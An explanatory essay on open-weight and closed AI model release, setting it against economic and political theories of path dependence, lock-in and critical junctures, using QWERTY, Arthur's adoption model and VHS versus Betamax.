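# Are open and closed AI ecosystems path dependent, and when do governance windows close?

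## What are open and closed AI ecosystems?

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) models in two broad ways. Some publish open models, as files that anyone may download, run and change. Others keep closed models on their own servers and sell access to them. An ecosystem then forms around each model, made up of adapted versions, software, hosting businesses, customers, and staff who know how to work with it. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. AI release is plausibly path dependent, since much of the early work on open models followed a leak in 2023. If early choices do limit later ones, governments and developers have a limited period, called a governance window, in which to change the outcome before doing so becomes too expensive or disruptive.

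### Weights, and who holds them

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little as the model processes huge quantities of text or images, until its output follows the patterns in that material. According to *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of these models by the software consultancy Scott Logic, people can then run the model without the training data, using only the weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine.

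The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), and fits on a home hard drive.

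An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, regardless of what the developer discloses about its data or code. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Most models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families are open-weight. A model family is a series of models from one developer under one name.

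Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed Chinese content rules and avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned a version with less of that bias. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers and under its terms.

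### From closed to fully open

AI systems can be released with different degrees of openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. The table uses the report's seven levels and includes one of Solaiman's examples in the last row.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
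| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
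| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

People usually call the top four rows closed. There, the developer can watch how customers use the model, limit or cut off an account, and correct the model for every user at once. The developer loses all of these abilities once people can download the model. Outsiders can then test it thoroughly and remove its safeguards.

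Sources can disagree about which systems belong in the lower rows. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open, but the later table puts it one step down because its licence restricts use. Developers also don't always choose which row their systems fall in. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

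"Open source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", although journalists and companies often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

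A model that anyone can download may still carry licence conditions. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, described the K3 licence as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive text common in software. The licence text that Willison quoted no longer uses that name. It requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. It is uncertain how far such clauses bind, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, as the analyst firm RedMonk notes in its survey *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

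### What grows around a model

The most visible growth is in derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced them across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the labels in which uploaders name the parent model. In their small example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Other derivatives in the data are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to a model, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, so it needs no access to the weights and also works on closed models.

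Compressed copies matter because large models are expensive to run. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer binary digits, which saves memory and time but loses some precision. At sixteen digits per weight, a common format, K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes; the published file averages about four and a half digits per weight. Third parties often do this work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia compressed and republished GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face used Nvidia's copy to investigate a break-in on its own systems in July 2026. Among models less than a year old, Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. Many users of an open model therefore depend on a volunteer group as well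 as on the developer.

Running the weights requires additional software. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular programs for this. Both run models from many developers. Another layer of software, called a harness, gives the model tools and instructions for a particular job. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, is built around a closed model family, while anyone can write a harness for an open-weight model.

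In an open ecosystem, hosting companies fill the role that the developer fills in a closed one. Few organisations own the machines to run K3, so most of its users rent it by API, as they would a closed model, but they can choose between hosts and switch without changing model. On the day the weights were released, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. These hosts depend on the licence terms remaining tolerable.

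Skills are harder to count. Staff learn how to phrase requests to a model, where it fails and how to test a new version. Only some of this knowledge carries over to a rival model. Staff build it up with closed models as much as with open ones.

Many firms depend on both open and closed ecosystems. The programming tools VS Code and Cursor, for example, work with both kinds of model. On the open side, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and verified accounts at over 30% of the Fortune 500, though an account shows interest rather than reliance. Stronger examples of reliance are the start-up Thinking Machines, which built the model options of its Tinker product entirely on open weights, and governments that want to adapt models to local data and run them on domestic hardware. Customers of a closed model depend on one company and on that company's government. According to Scott Logic,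 Anthropic temporarily took its Fable 5 model offline in June 2026 after US officials gave it 90 minutes to restrict access.

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, in June 2018. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI offered it only through an API, which at first accepted only queries. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

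In February 2023 Meta made the weights of LLaMA available to academic researchers. The weights leaked a week later and spread widely. A few months afterwards, Meta published LLaMA 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use, but companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to request a separate licence.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights, API, chat app and technical report together. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on several benchmarks. That August, OpenAI published open weights for the first time since GPT-2. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026 and had released an open-weight version by December.

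Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. On 6 October, the French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-weight model. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October, when *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the release. Mistral had kept training the model after the preview opened, so the published version is stronger than the previewed one.

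On 1 December 2026, Amazon introduced Ergo, its first in-house open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion weights (Amazon, 2026). Customers can download it from Hugging Face or rent it on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026).

A model does not always become open on its launch date. RedMonk observed that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers, when they publish weights at all, have often taken 100 days or more. Ergo does not fit that pattern because its weights came out with the announcement.

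### Four meanings of lock-in

Lock-in means that people keep choosing an option because each of them would be worse off switching. The term can refer to four different conditions when applied loosely to AI release, and each condition needs its own evidence.

One is attachment to a model family. A company that has fine-tuned several Qwen models and written its tests around them may find it expensive to move to Llama. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, gave 151,448. These counts show that Qwen is popular, but showing lock-in would require following the same developers over time to see whether they stay when a better model appears and how much it costs them to leave.

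Attachment to open or closed release is separate from attachment to a model family. A firm that switches from Claude to GPT changes family but still uses a closed model, and one that switches from Llama to Qwen still downloads weights. For developers, the useful evidence is whether each new model is released the same way as the last. RedMonk found that 51% of the 96 models it tracks are open in some way, but this snapshot cannot show whether the companies behind them feel bound to continue.

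The permanence of a single release does not depend on anyone's preferences. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A model can also persist when nobody wants it anymore. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 drew a disproportionate share of raw downloads because outdated software kept fetching them automatically, though they saw hardly any real use. The technical facts that matter are how many copies exist, what they can do, and whether anything can limit the harm from them.

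Whether rules and norms last depends on politics. Solaiman found in 2023 that no standards body existed to define a responsible release, so individual developers chose their own practices, such as Mistral's three weeks of testing with government authorities. Such testing would become a norm if developers came to expect it of each other, and a rule if a legislature required it. Opponents could later try to undo either. A rule could govern the next release without removing existing copies. Similarly, the LLaMA leak made one set of weights impossible to recall but did not oblige Meta to publish another.

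## How can an early accident decide which technology wins?

Economic theory has mostly dealt with markets that reach one predictable outcome, whatever order people buy in. In the 1980s two Stanford University economists, Paul David and W. Brian Arthur, described markets that behave differently. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a series of economic changes path dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly influence its outcome. His example was the arrangement of letters on a keyboard.

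### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see what it printed. Bars that followed each other too quickly jammed, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years moving the keys out of their original alphabetical order to reduce the jams. In 1873 Remington, an arms maker, took on manufacturing the machine, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

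QWERTY's early lead was small. The machine cost $125 and went on sale during a depression, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Over the next decade, rival inventors sold machines that had no typebars and so could not jam. Some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s American manufacturers were converging on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

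David's explanation is based on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines, but they had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another employer. Offices therefore wanted the keyboard that most typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the one that most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY by one group gave the other more reason to choose it. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

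David believed the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard, but Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival. David's account of how the industry converged could be right whether or not QWERTY is worse. He also warned that one story cannot show how much of the economy works this way.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

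Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) modeled this kind of process mathematically. Leading journals rejected the paper four times in six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute profile *W. Brian Arthur*. The *Economic Journal* published a version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each must pick A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An option's value to a newcomer combines their own taste with a benefit that grows with the number of people who already use it. Arthur wrote these values as letters, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose a person's favourite is worth 10 points more to them than the other option, and each existing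 user adds 2 points to an option's value.

Someone who prefers B then gets 10 + 2 × (users of B) from choosing B, and 2 × (users of A) from choosing A. They choose A only if 2 × (users of A − users of B) is more than 10, so A must lead by more than 5 users. If A leads by exactly 5, the options tie, and we assume the newcomer follows their own taste. Likewise, someone who prefers A chooses B only if B leads by more than 5 users.

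While neither option leads by more than 5, everyone picks their favourite. A's lead is therefore a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Suppose chance eventually brings A to 21 users and B to 15. A newcomer who prefers B would get 40 points from B (10 for taste and 30 for its users) but 42 from A, so they choose A. The lead rises to 7, so the next person who prefers B has even more reason to choose A, and nobody picks B again. If B reaches a lead of 6 first, nobody picks A again.

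The walk is certain to reach one of these limits eventually. With limits six steps away on either side, it takes 6 × 6 = 36 adoptions on average, but in one run out of 32 the first six arrivals all have the same preference and the contest ends there. From an even start each option wins half the time, but A's chance of winning rises to 58% once it leads by one user and 75% once it leads by three. These odds follow from the "gambler's ruin" problem in probability theory. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical restatement, refers readers to it.

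The order of arrival alone can change which technology wins. Suppose six of twelve people prefer A and six prefer B. If the six who prefer A arrive first, A gains its lead of 6 and the other six join it, so all twelve use A. If the six who prefer B arrive first, all twelve use B. If the two groups alternate, each option ends up with six users and neither has won yet. Only the order differs between these cases, so someone who knew the people, their tastes and the technologies, but not the order, could predict that one option would eventually take over, but not which one.

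### When early accidents wash out

Early accidents have lasting effects in this model only because each person who adopts an option makes it more attractive to the next, which economists call increasing returns. The table shows what happens to the same population when adoption makes no difference to an option's appeal or reduces it.

| Effect of each existing user | A's lead over B | Split after 10,000 adopters |
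|---|---|---|
| None (constant returns) | Wanders freely, but is typically only about 100 after 10,000 adopters | Close to 50–50, typically within about half a percentage point |
| Subtracts 2 points (diminishing returns) | Never exceeds 6 in either direction | 50–50, to within 0.03 of a percentage point |
| Adds 2 points (increasing returns) | Keeps growing once it reaches 6 | On average, all but 15 people use the same option |

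With constant returns, everyone always follows their own taste. Lucky streaks still occur, but the total number of users grows much faster than the lead, so the streaks stop mattering. With diminishing returns, an option gets worse as more people use it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. If A gets 6 users ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and the lead shrinks.

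Path dependence can also produce a lasting split instead of a single winner. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two thirds. The same draw from an evenly mixed urn of 1,000 balls would raise it by only 0.05 of a percentage point. By analogy, a lasting split between open and closed AI models could be path dependent.

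### How a worse option can win

Suppose people who prefer B still value it 10 points more than A, but people who prefer A value it only 6 points more than B. B is now better for the population as a whole, by an average of 2 points per person. People who prefer A choose B once it leads by 4, while people who prefer B don't choose A until it leads by 6. This helps B, but A still takes the market in four runs out of ten.

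A worse option can also win even when chance plays no part. Suppose everyone has the same tastes. A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each user, and B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first person chooses A, which raises it to 11, so the second person chooses A as well, and B never gets a user. From the fourth person onward, each would have been better off if everyone had chosen B from the start. After ten adoptions, A gives the next person 20 points, while B would have given 28 if the first ten people had used it. Everyone chose the better option at the time, but nobody had a reason to accept a worse product to improve B for later users. Persuading someone to switch also becomes harder with every adoption.

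Arthur suspected that something like this happened to cars. In North America, petrol engines gained a decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers then put petrol cars into mass production. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car's propulsion system could weigh the same as an ordinary car's, with no higher fuel cost. Steam may therefore have been a lost opportunity, but an engineering estimate can't show how steam cars would actually have developed. Arthur himself advised caution about such claims. His more secure point was that petrol's dominance doesn't prove it was the better technology in 1896.

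Arthur's model leaves out several things that could prevent lock-in or change who wins. Its adopters cannot wait or switch later, and nobody owns the technologies, so no company can cut prices to catch up. AI models have owners, who set prices and licence terms, and a customer who rents a model can switch when a better one appears. Arthur also noted that the benefit of extra users may level off. If existing users could add at most 8 points to an option, that benefit could never outweigh a 10-point difference in taste, and A and B would share the market indefinitely.

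### What makes an option more attractive as it spreads

Pierson lists four sources of increasing returns, drawn from Arthur's later work: fixed costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Coordination covers the direct benefit of having other users, usually called a network effect, and the benefit of complementary products. David, Arthur and Pierson wrote before today's AI models existed, so any AI counterparts are analogies, and they may or may not be strong enough to cause lock-in.

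Fixed costs favour a technology that already has many users, because each user has to cover a smaller share. The developer of a popular closed model can spread the cost of training over its customers and put their fees towards the next model. Releasing a model's weights may weaken this advantage, since other companies can host the model and collect some of the fees. Customers have fixed costs too. A company that has bought servers to run downloaded models has a reason to keep using open weights, though not necessarily from the same developer.

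Learning improves both the product and the people who use it. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of real designs in flight. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and apply what it learns to the next version. With an open model, people outside the developer do much of the learning, and they publish fine-tuned versions, tests and advice. Rivals can learn from that work too, so it may help open models in general more than it helps any one model family.

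A network effect makes each additional user directly valuable to the others, as typists and offices were to each other. For example, an adapter normally works only with the model it was made for, so the more people publish adapters for a particular Qwen model, the more a newcomer gains by choosing that model. Users of closed models can similarly share prompts and instructions, but not altered weights.

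Complementary products come from other suppliers and make the main product more useful, as roads and fuel stations do for cars. For AI models, they include hosting services, chips and software that runs the weights, such as vLLM and SGLang. A complement helps the models it works with, so improvements to vLLM or SGLang make open weights more attractive in general, while improvements to Claude Code make one closed family more attractive.

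Expectations can be self-fulfilling. A start-up that thinks developers will stop publishing competitive weights has little reason to build a business on them. If many start-ups think so, fewer make tools for open models, and developers have less to gain from publishing. Confidence that developers will keep publishing can have the opposite effect. According to Arthur, lock-in can become more likely when adopters correctly anticipate later adopters' choices.

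AI may also face diminishing returns. Running models takes chips and electricity, and if these are scarce, a popular model may become slower or more expensive as its users compete for them. A rival with spare capacity could then attract some of those users, much as the less crowded option does in Arthur's model.

### Path dependence in politics

The term "path dependence" took on looser meanings as it spread beyond economics. Page (2006) observed in *Path Dependence* that it first referred to the effects of small early advantages and shocks, then grew to cover almost any process with increasing returns. Some social scientists use it even more broadly, to mean that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson prefers a narrow meaning, in which each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely because leaving the path becomes less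 attractive compared with staying on it.

He argues that politics is especially prone to this. Laws apply even to people who dislike them, and those people usually cannot switch to an alternative as a dissatisfied customer can. Joining a campaign or a new party makes sense mainly if you expect others to join too. People in power can rewrite the rules to help them stay there. The results of a policy are also often hard to measure, so mistakes can go uncorrected for years.

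Pierson supports the argument with Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. The figures show that large organisations can last a long time, but not why. A group may survive because each generation still wants what it offers.

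Markets have some protection against bad paths, because investors can profit by backing an option that will pay off later. Pierson thinks this protection is much weaker in politics. Politicians who must soon face voters suffer the political damage from a reform now, while the benefits may arrive under someone else. He cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that he called "some other guy's problem". Politicians may also make a law hard to repeal, to protect it from their opponents.

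If a government required a licence to publish the weights of powerful AI models, it would need an office to issue licences, and developers would hire staff to obtain them. Companies that had already paid to comply might then defend the requirement because it held back new competitors. If years passed without a rule, more businesses could come to depend on open weights and have reason to lobby against restrictions.

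Governments can also make everyone change at once, which is difficult in a market of separate buyers. Pierson mentions Britain's move to the metric system, but he considers it a modest case because switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was coordination. Change continues under path dependence in his sense, but the options stay narrower until something weakens or overwhelms the processes that keep people on the path.

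### Critical junctures

In political science, a critical juncture is a period in which an institution could plausibly go in several directions. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short time when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period has to be short compared with the time over which its consequences unfold. A decade could be a critical juncture for something that happened a century later, but not for something that happened the following year.

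In Arthur's account, small accidents can decide a contest. He imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light could lead more drivers to use one side, and everyone would eventually follow. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that, in practice, governments often chose the side. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. In politics, they argue, the decisions of powerful people usually matter more at such moments than a series of small accidents. Pierson allows for both, since a minor event at the right time can also have lasting effects if increasing returns follow.

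A critical juncture can also end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen count cases where leaders seriously considered an alternative and then kept the existing arrangement. Researchers who study only the cases that ended in change will misjudge what caused the change. A critical juncture for one institution also need not be one for another, even in the same country and year.

The LLaMA leak resembles one of Arthur's small events, while the later publication of LLaMA 2 was a deliberate choice by a powerful company, Meta. That period may have been a critical juncture for Meta's release policy but not for government rules. The leak may also have changed little, because Meta was already sharing the weights with researchers and might have published a successor anyway. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend settling such questions by reconstructing the decision step by step, including the options that were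 realistic at the time. For LLaMA 2, that would mean finding out whether Meta's managers seriously considered keeping the model closed.

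## What do the skeptics of path dependence say?

The best-known skeptics are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They accept that old choices limit later ones, as when a factory keeps an outdated machine because a new one costs too much, but they doubt that markets often stay stuck with a worse product when people know of a better one and could afford to switch. Much of their argument concerns the QWERTY keyboard, which other economists had used as the main example of such a failure.

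### The keyboard trials

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard in 1936. The most impressive evidence for it came from a 1944 US Navy trial, which seemed to show that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. David repeated the claim in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several libraries for the Navy's report before getting a copy from a group called Dvorak International. They described what they found in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a retelling of their 1990 article.

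Fourteen Navy typists practised on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. The report didn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

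Dvorak ran the trial himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for earlier studies.

Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, in 1956, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank that later published a book by Liebowitz and Margolis. Ten government typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Some critics said his test was also biased, in favour of QWERTY, and its sample of twenty typists was small.

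Other researchers also found that retraining was slow. After 104 hours of training at Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had reached only 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, cited ergonomic studies that estimated that Dvorak was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY.

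Suppose Dvorak is 5% faster and retraining takes 100 hours. A typist would need 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up that time. Someone who types for an hour a day would need more than five years. So even a real but small advantage might not justify retraining people who already type well. This doesn't apply to beginners, who have to learn some layout anyway. Software can now change a computer's keyboard layout at almost no cost, and Liebowitz and Margolis took the lack of interest in Dvorak as a sign that it offers little. But most keyboards still come with QWERTY printed on them, and people who learn Dvorak may have to use other people's machines.

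Liebowitz and Margolis also rejected a popular story that QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of his day, used a QWERTY machine to win a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Newspapers from 1888 and 1889 reported many contests, with strong results on several machines. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. McGurrin had won a five-minute dictation contest the previous August at 95.8 words a minute.

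These reports make it unlikely that one lucky contest decided the outcome. They are weaker evidence against David's explanation that typists and offices each chose the keyboard the other already used. Liebowitz and Margolis found that changing a typewriter's keys cost only $5 in the 1930s, which fits David's view that typists' training rather than the machines kept offices on QWERTY.

### VHS against Betamax

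Arthur also used home video recorders as an example. In his 1990 account, the VHS and Betamax formats started roughly level, and luck and corporate manoeuvring helped VHS win. He added that if Betamax was technically better, as some people claimed, the market had not chosen the best format. Liebowitz and Margolis gave a different account in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995).

Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and at first recorded one hour. The Japanese company JVC chose a larger cassette for VHS, which held more tape and could record for longer at the same picture quality. The American company RCA, which was negotiating to sell VHS machines, wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, or about three hours. Six weeks later JVC's parent company, Matsushita,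 had one that could record for four hours.

RCA put a VHS recorder on sale in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, but VHS was ahead within months. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. The difference in picture quality seems to have been small. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and found no difference once.

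On this account, Betamax had the early lead but lost to VHS in Europe and Japan as well as the United States because most buyers preferred VHS. That makes VHS's win a poor example of lock-in to a worse product. But it doesn't show how hard VHS would have been to replace, because VHS arrived before most households owned a recorder, when few buyers had tapes or machines to give up.

### Three degrees of path dependence

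Liebowitz and Margolis thought other economists were using "path dependence" for three different situations. They illustrated each with a version of the story of VHS and Betamax, though they did not believe Betamax was better.

| Degree | What happens | Version of the video story |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm | The formats are equally good, and chance favours VHS |
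| Second | People later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew | Betamax turns out to be better, but only after VHS has won |
| Third | People stay with, or once chose, a worse option although someone knew of a better one and a practical way to reach it | Most buyers prefer Betamax, but each is unaware that the others do too |

They regarded only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. First-degree cases are everywhere, since people inherit buildings, languages, laws and skills from the past. Second-degree cases are unavoidable when people make long-lasting decisions without knowing the future. A company that builds its software around the best available AI model may regret it when a rival improves, but this doesn't mean the company chose badly.

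The third degree is hard to satisfy because it takes the cost of switching into account. If moving everyone to Betamax would cost more than they would gain, keeping VHS is the right decision, even if Betamax would have been the better choice at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis complained that other writers used evidence of harmless or unforeseeable effects to support claims about avoidable mistakes. They counted David's 1985 article as an example because he wrote that the typewriter industry had standardised on the "wrong system" and blamed decentralised decisions for keeping it there.

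### Why owners might correct mistakes

In Arthur's model, adopters choose between two technologies that nobody owns. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this left out owners, the people with the most reason to prevent a bad outcome. If a better technology would create more value, its owner can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

In the earlier example, A started at 10 points and gained 1 with each user, while B started at 8 and gained 2 but never got a user. If B had an owner, the owner could have changed that by paying the first person slightly more than 2 points to choose B. The second person would then find both options worth 10, so a tiny payment would be enough to persuade them. The third would get 12 from B and need no payment.

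A's owner could respond with payments too, but B's owner could afford to offer more, because ten people would get 170 points in total from B and 145 from A. Liebowitz and Margolis made the same argument about towns. A landowner who expects a site to become valuable can attract the first businesses with cheap leases, then charge higher rents once others want to be near them. Companies can also use guarantees, rentals, advertising and free training to reduce the risk of adopting something new.

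For this to work, the owner must know that B will be better, have money to spend before the benefits arrive, and be able to charge later users. Publishing a model's weights under a permissive licence makes it harder to charge later users. A developer that publishes weights this way may therefore have less reason to pay for early adoption, unless it earns money another way, as Amazon does by renting out Ergo through its hosting service, Bedrock.

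Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (*American Economic Review*, 2009) tested whether people get stuck on a worse platform by having them choose repeatedly between competing platforms in a laboratory. In 60 runs, participants never did, even when the worse platform had a substantial head start (quoted in Klein, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, 2009). This is good evidence that an early lead does not always produce lock-in. However, people in a laboratory have not spent years learning one platform, and they may find it easier to tell which is better than they would in a real market.

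### Replies to the skeptics

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, answered that path dependence describes how a process works, not whether its result is efficient. A process can depend heavily on early events and still end well. For example, a country that drives on the left because of a chance event long ago may be no worse off for it, but that event is still part of the explanation for why it drives on the left.

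He also objected to the definition of the third degree, which covers only cases where everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it. Sensible people would already have made such a change, so these cases must be extremely rare. The skeptics could therefore dismiss path dependence by counting only these cases as serious.

This objection is strong for mistakes that people could correct today but weaker for past mistakes, because Liebowitz and Margolis also included cases where a better choice was available earlier but no longer is. The economist Richard Langlois stressed the same point in *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009), where he described the test as whether people could have prevented the outcome beforehand. But preventing it required someone to know enough at the time, and early adopters of a new technology rarely do. In David's view, most pioneers act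 sensibly for their own purposes but fail to foresee what others will build on their work. Neither side in the video contest, for example, anticipated how important film rentals would become.

David also thought that the skeptics were overlooking the cost of living with earlier choices. People usually patch a bad system before it becomes disastrous, and the money they spend on patches then looks like ordinary investment. His example in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) was the millennium bug, a flaw that left old software unable to handle dates after 1999. Companies delayed repairs for as long as they could, and he put the likely cost at $300 billion. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey replied that this was small compared with the world economy.

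McCloskey had also asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a better keyboard if one existed. David considered the question circular. A company decides what pays given the skills that typists already have, so its decision can't settle the dispute over whether everyone would have been better off with a different standard.

The two sides therefore disagree about who has to prove what. Liebowitz and Margolis want anyone who alleges a market failure to identify a practical alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of the policy needed to reach it. David replied that when each adoption encourages more, economic theory gives no reason to assume that the market found the best option, so people who think it did should provide evidence too. The skeptics' demand seems reasonable for a government considering an expensive intervention, but less so for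 historians, who may only want to explain why one technology won.

Brad DeLong, another economist, accepted that nobody knows which keyboard is better and argued that this counts against the skeptics, because a good system for choosing standards would have found out within a century. His argument, quoted in the hostile blog post *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), works only if the answer was worth finding, and it may not have been if the keyboards differ by a few per cent.

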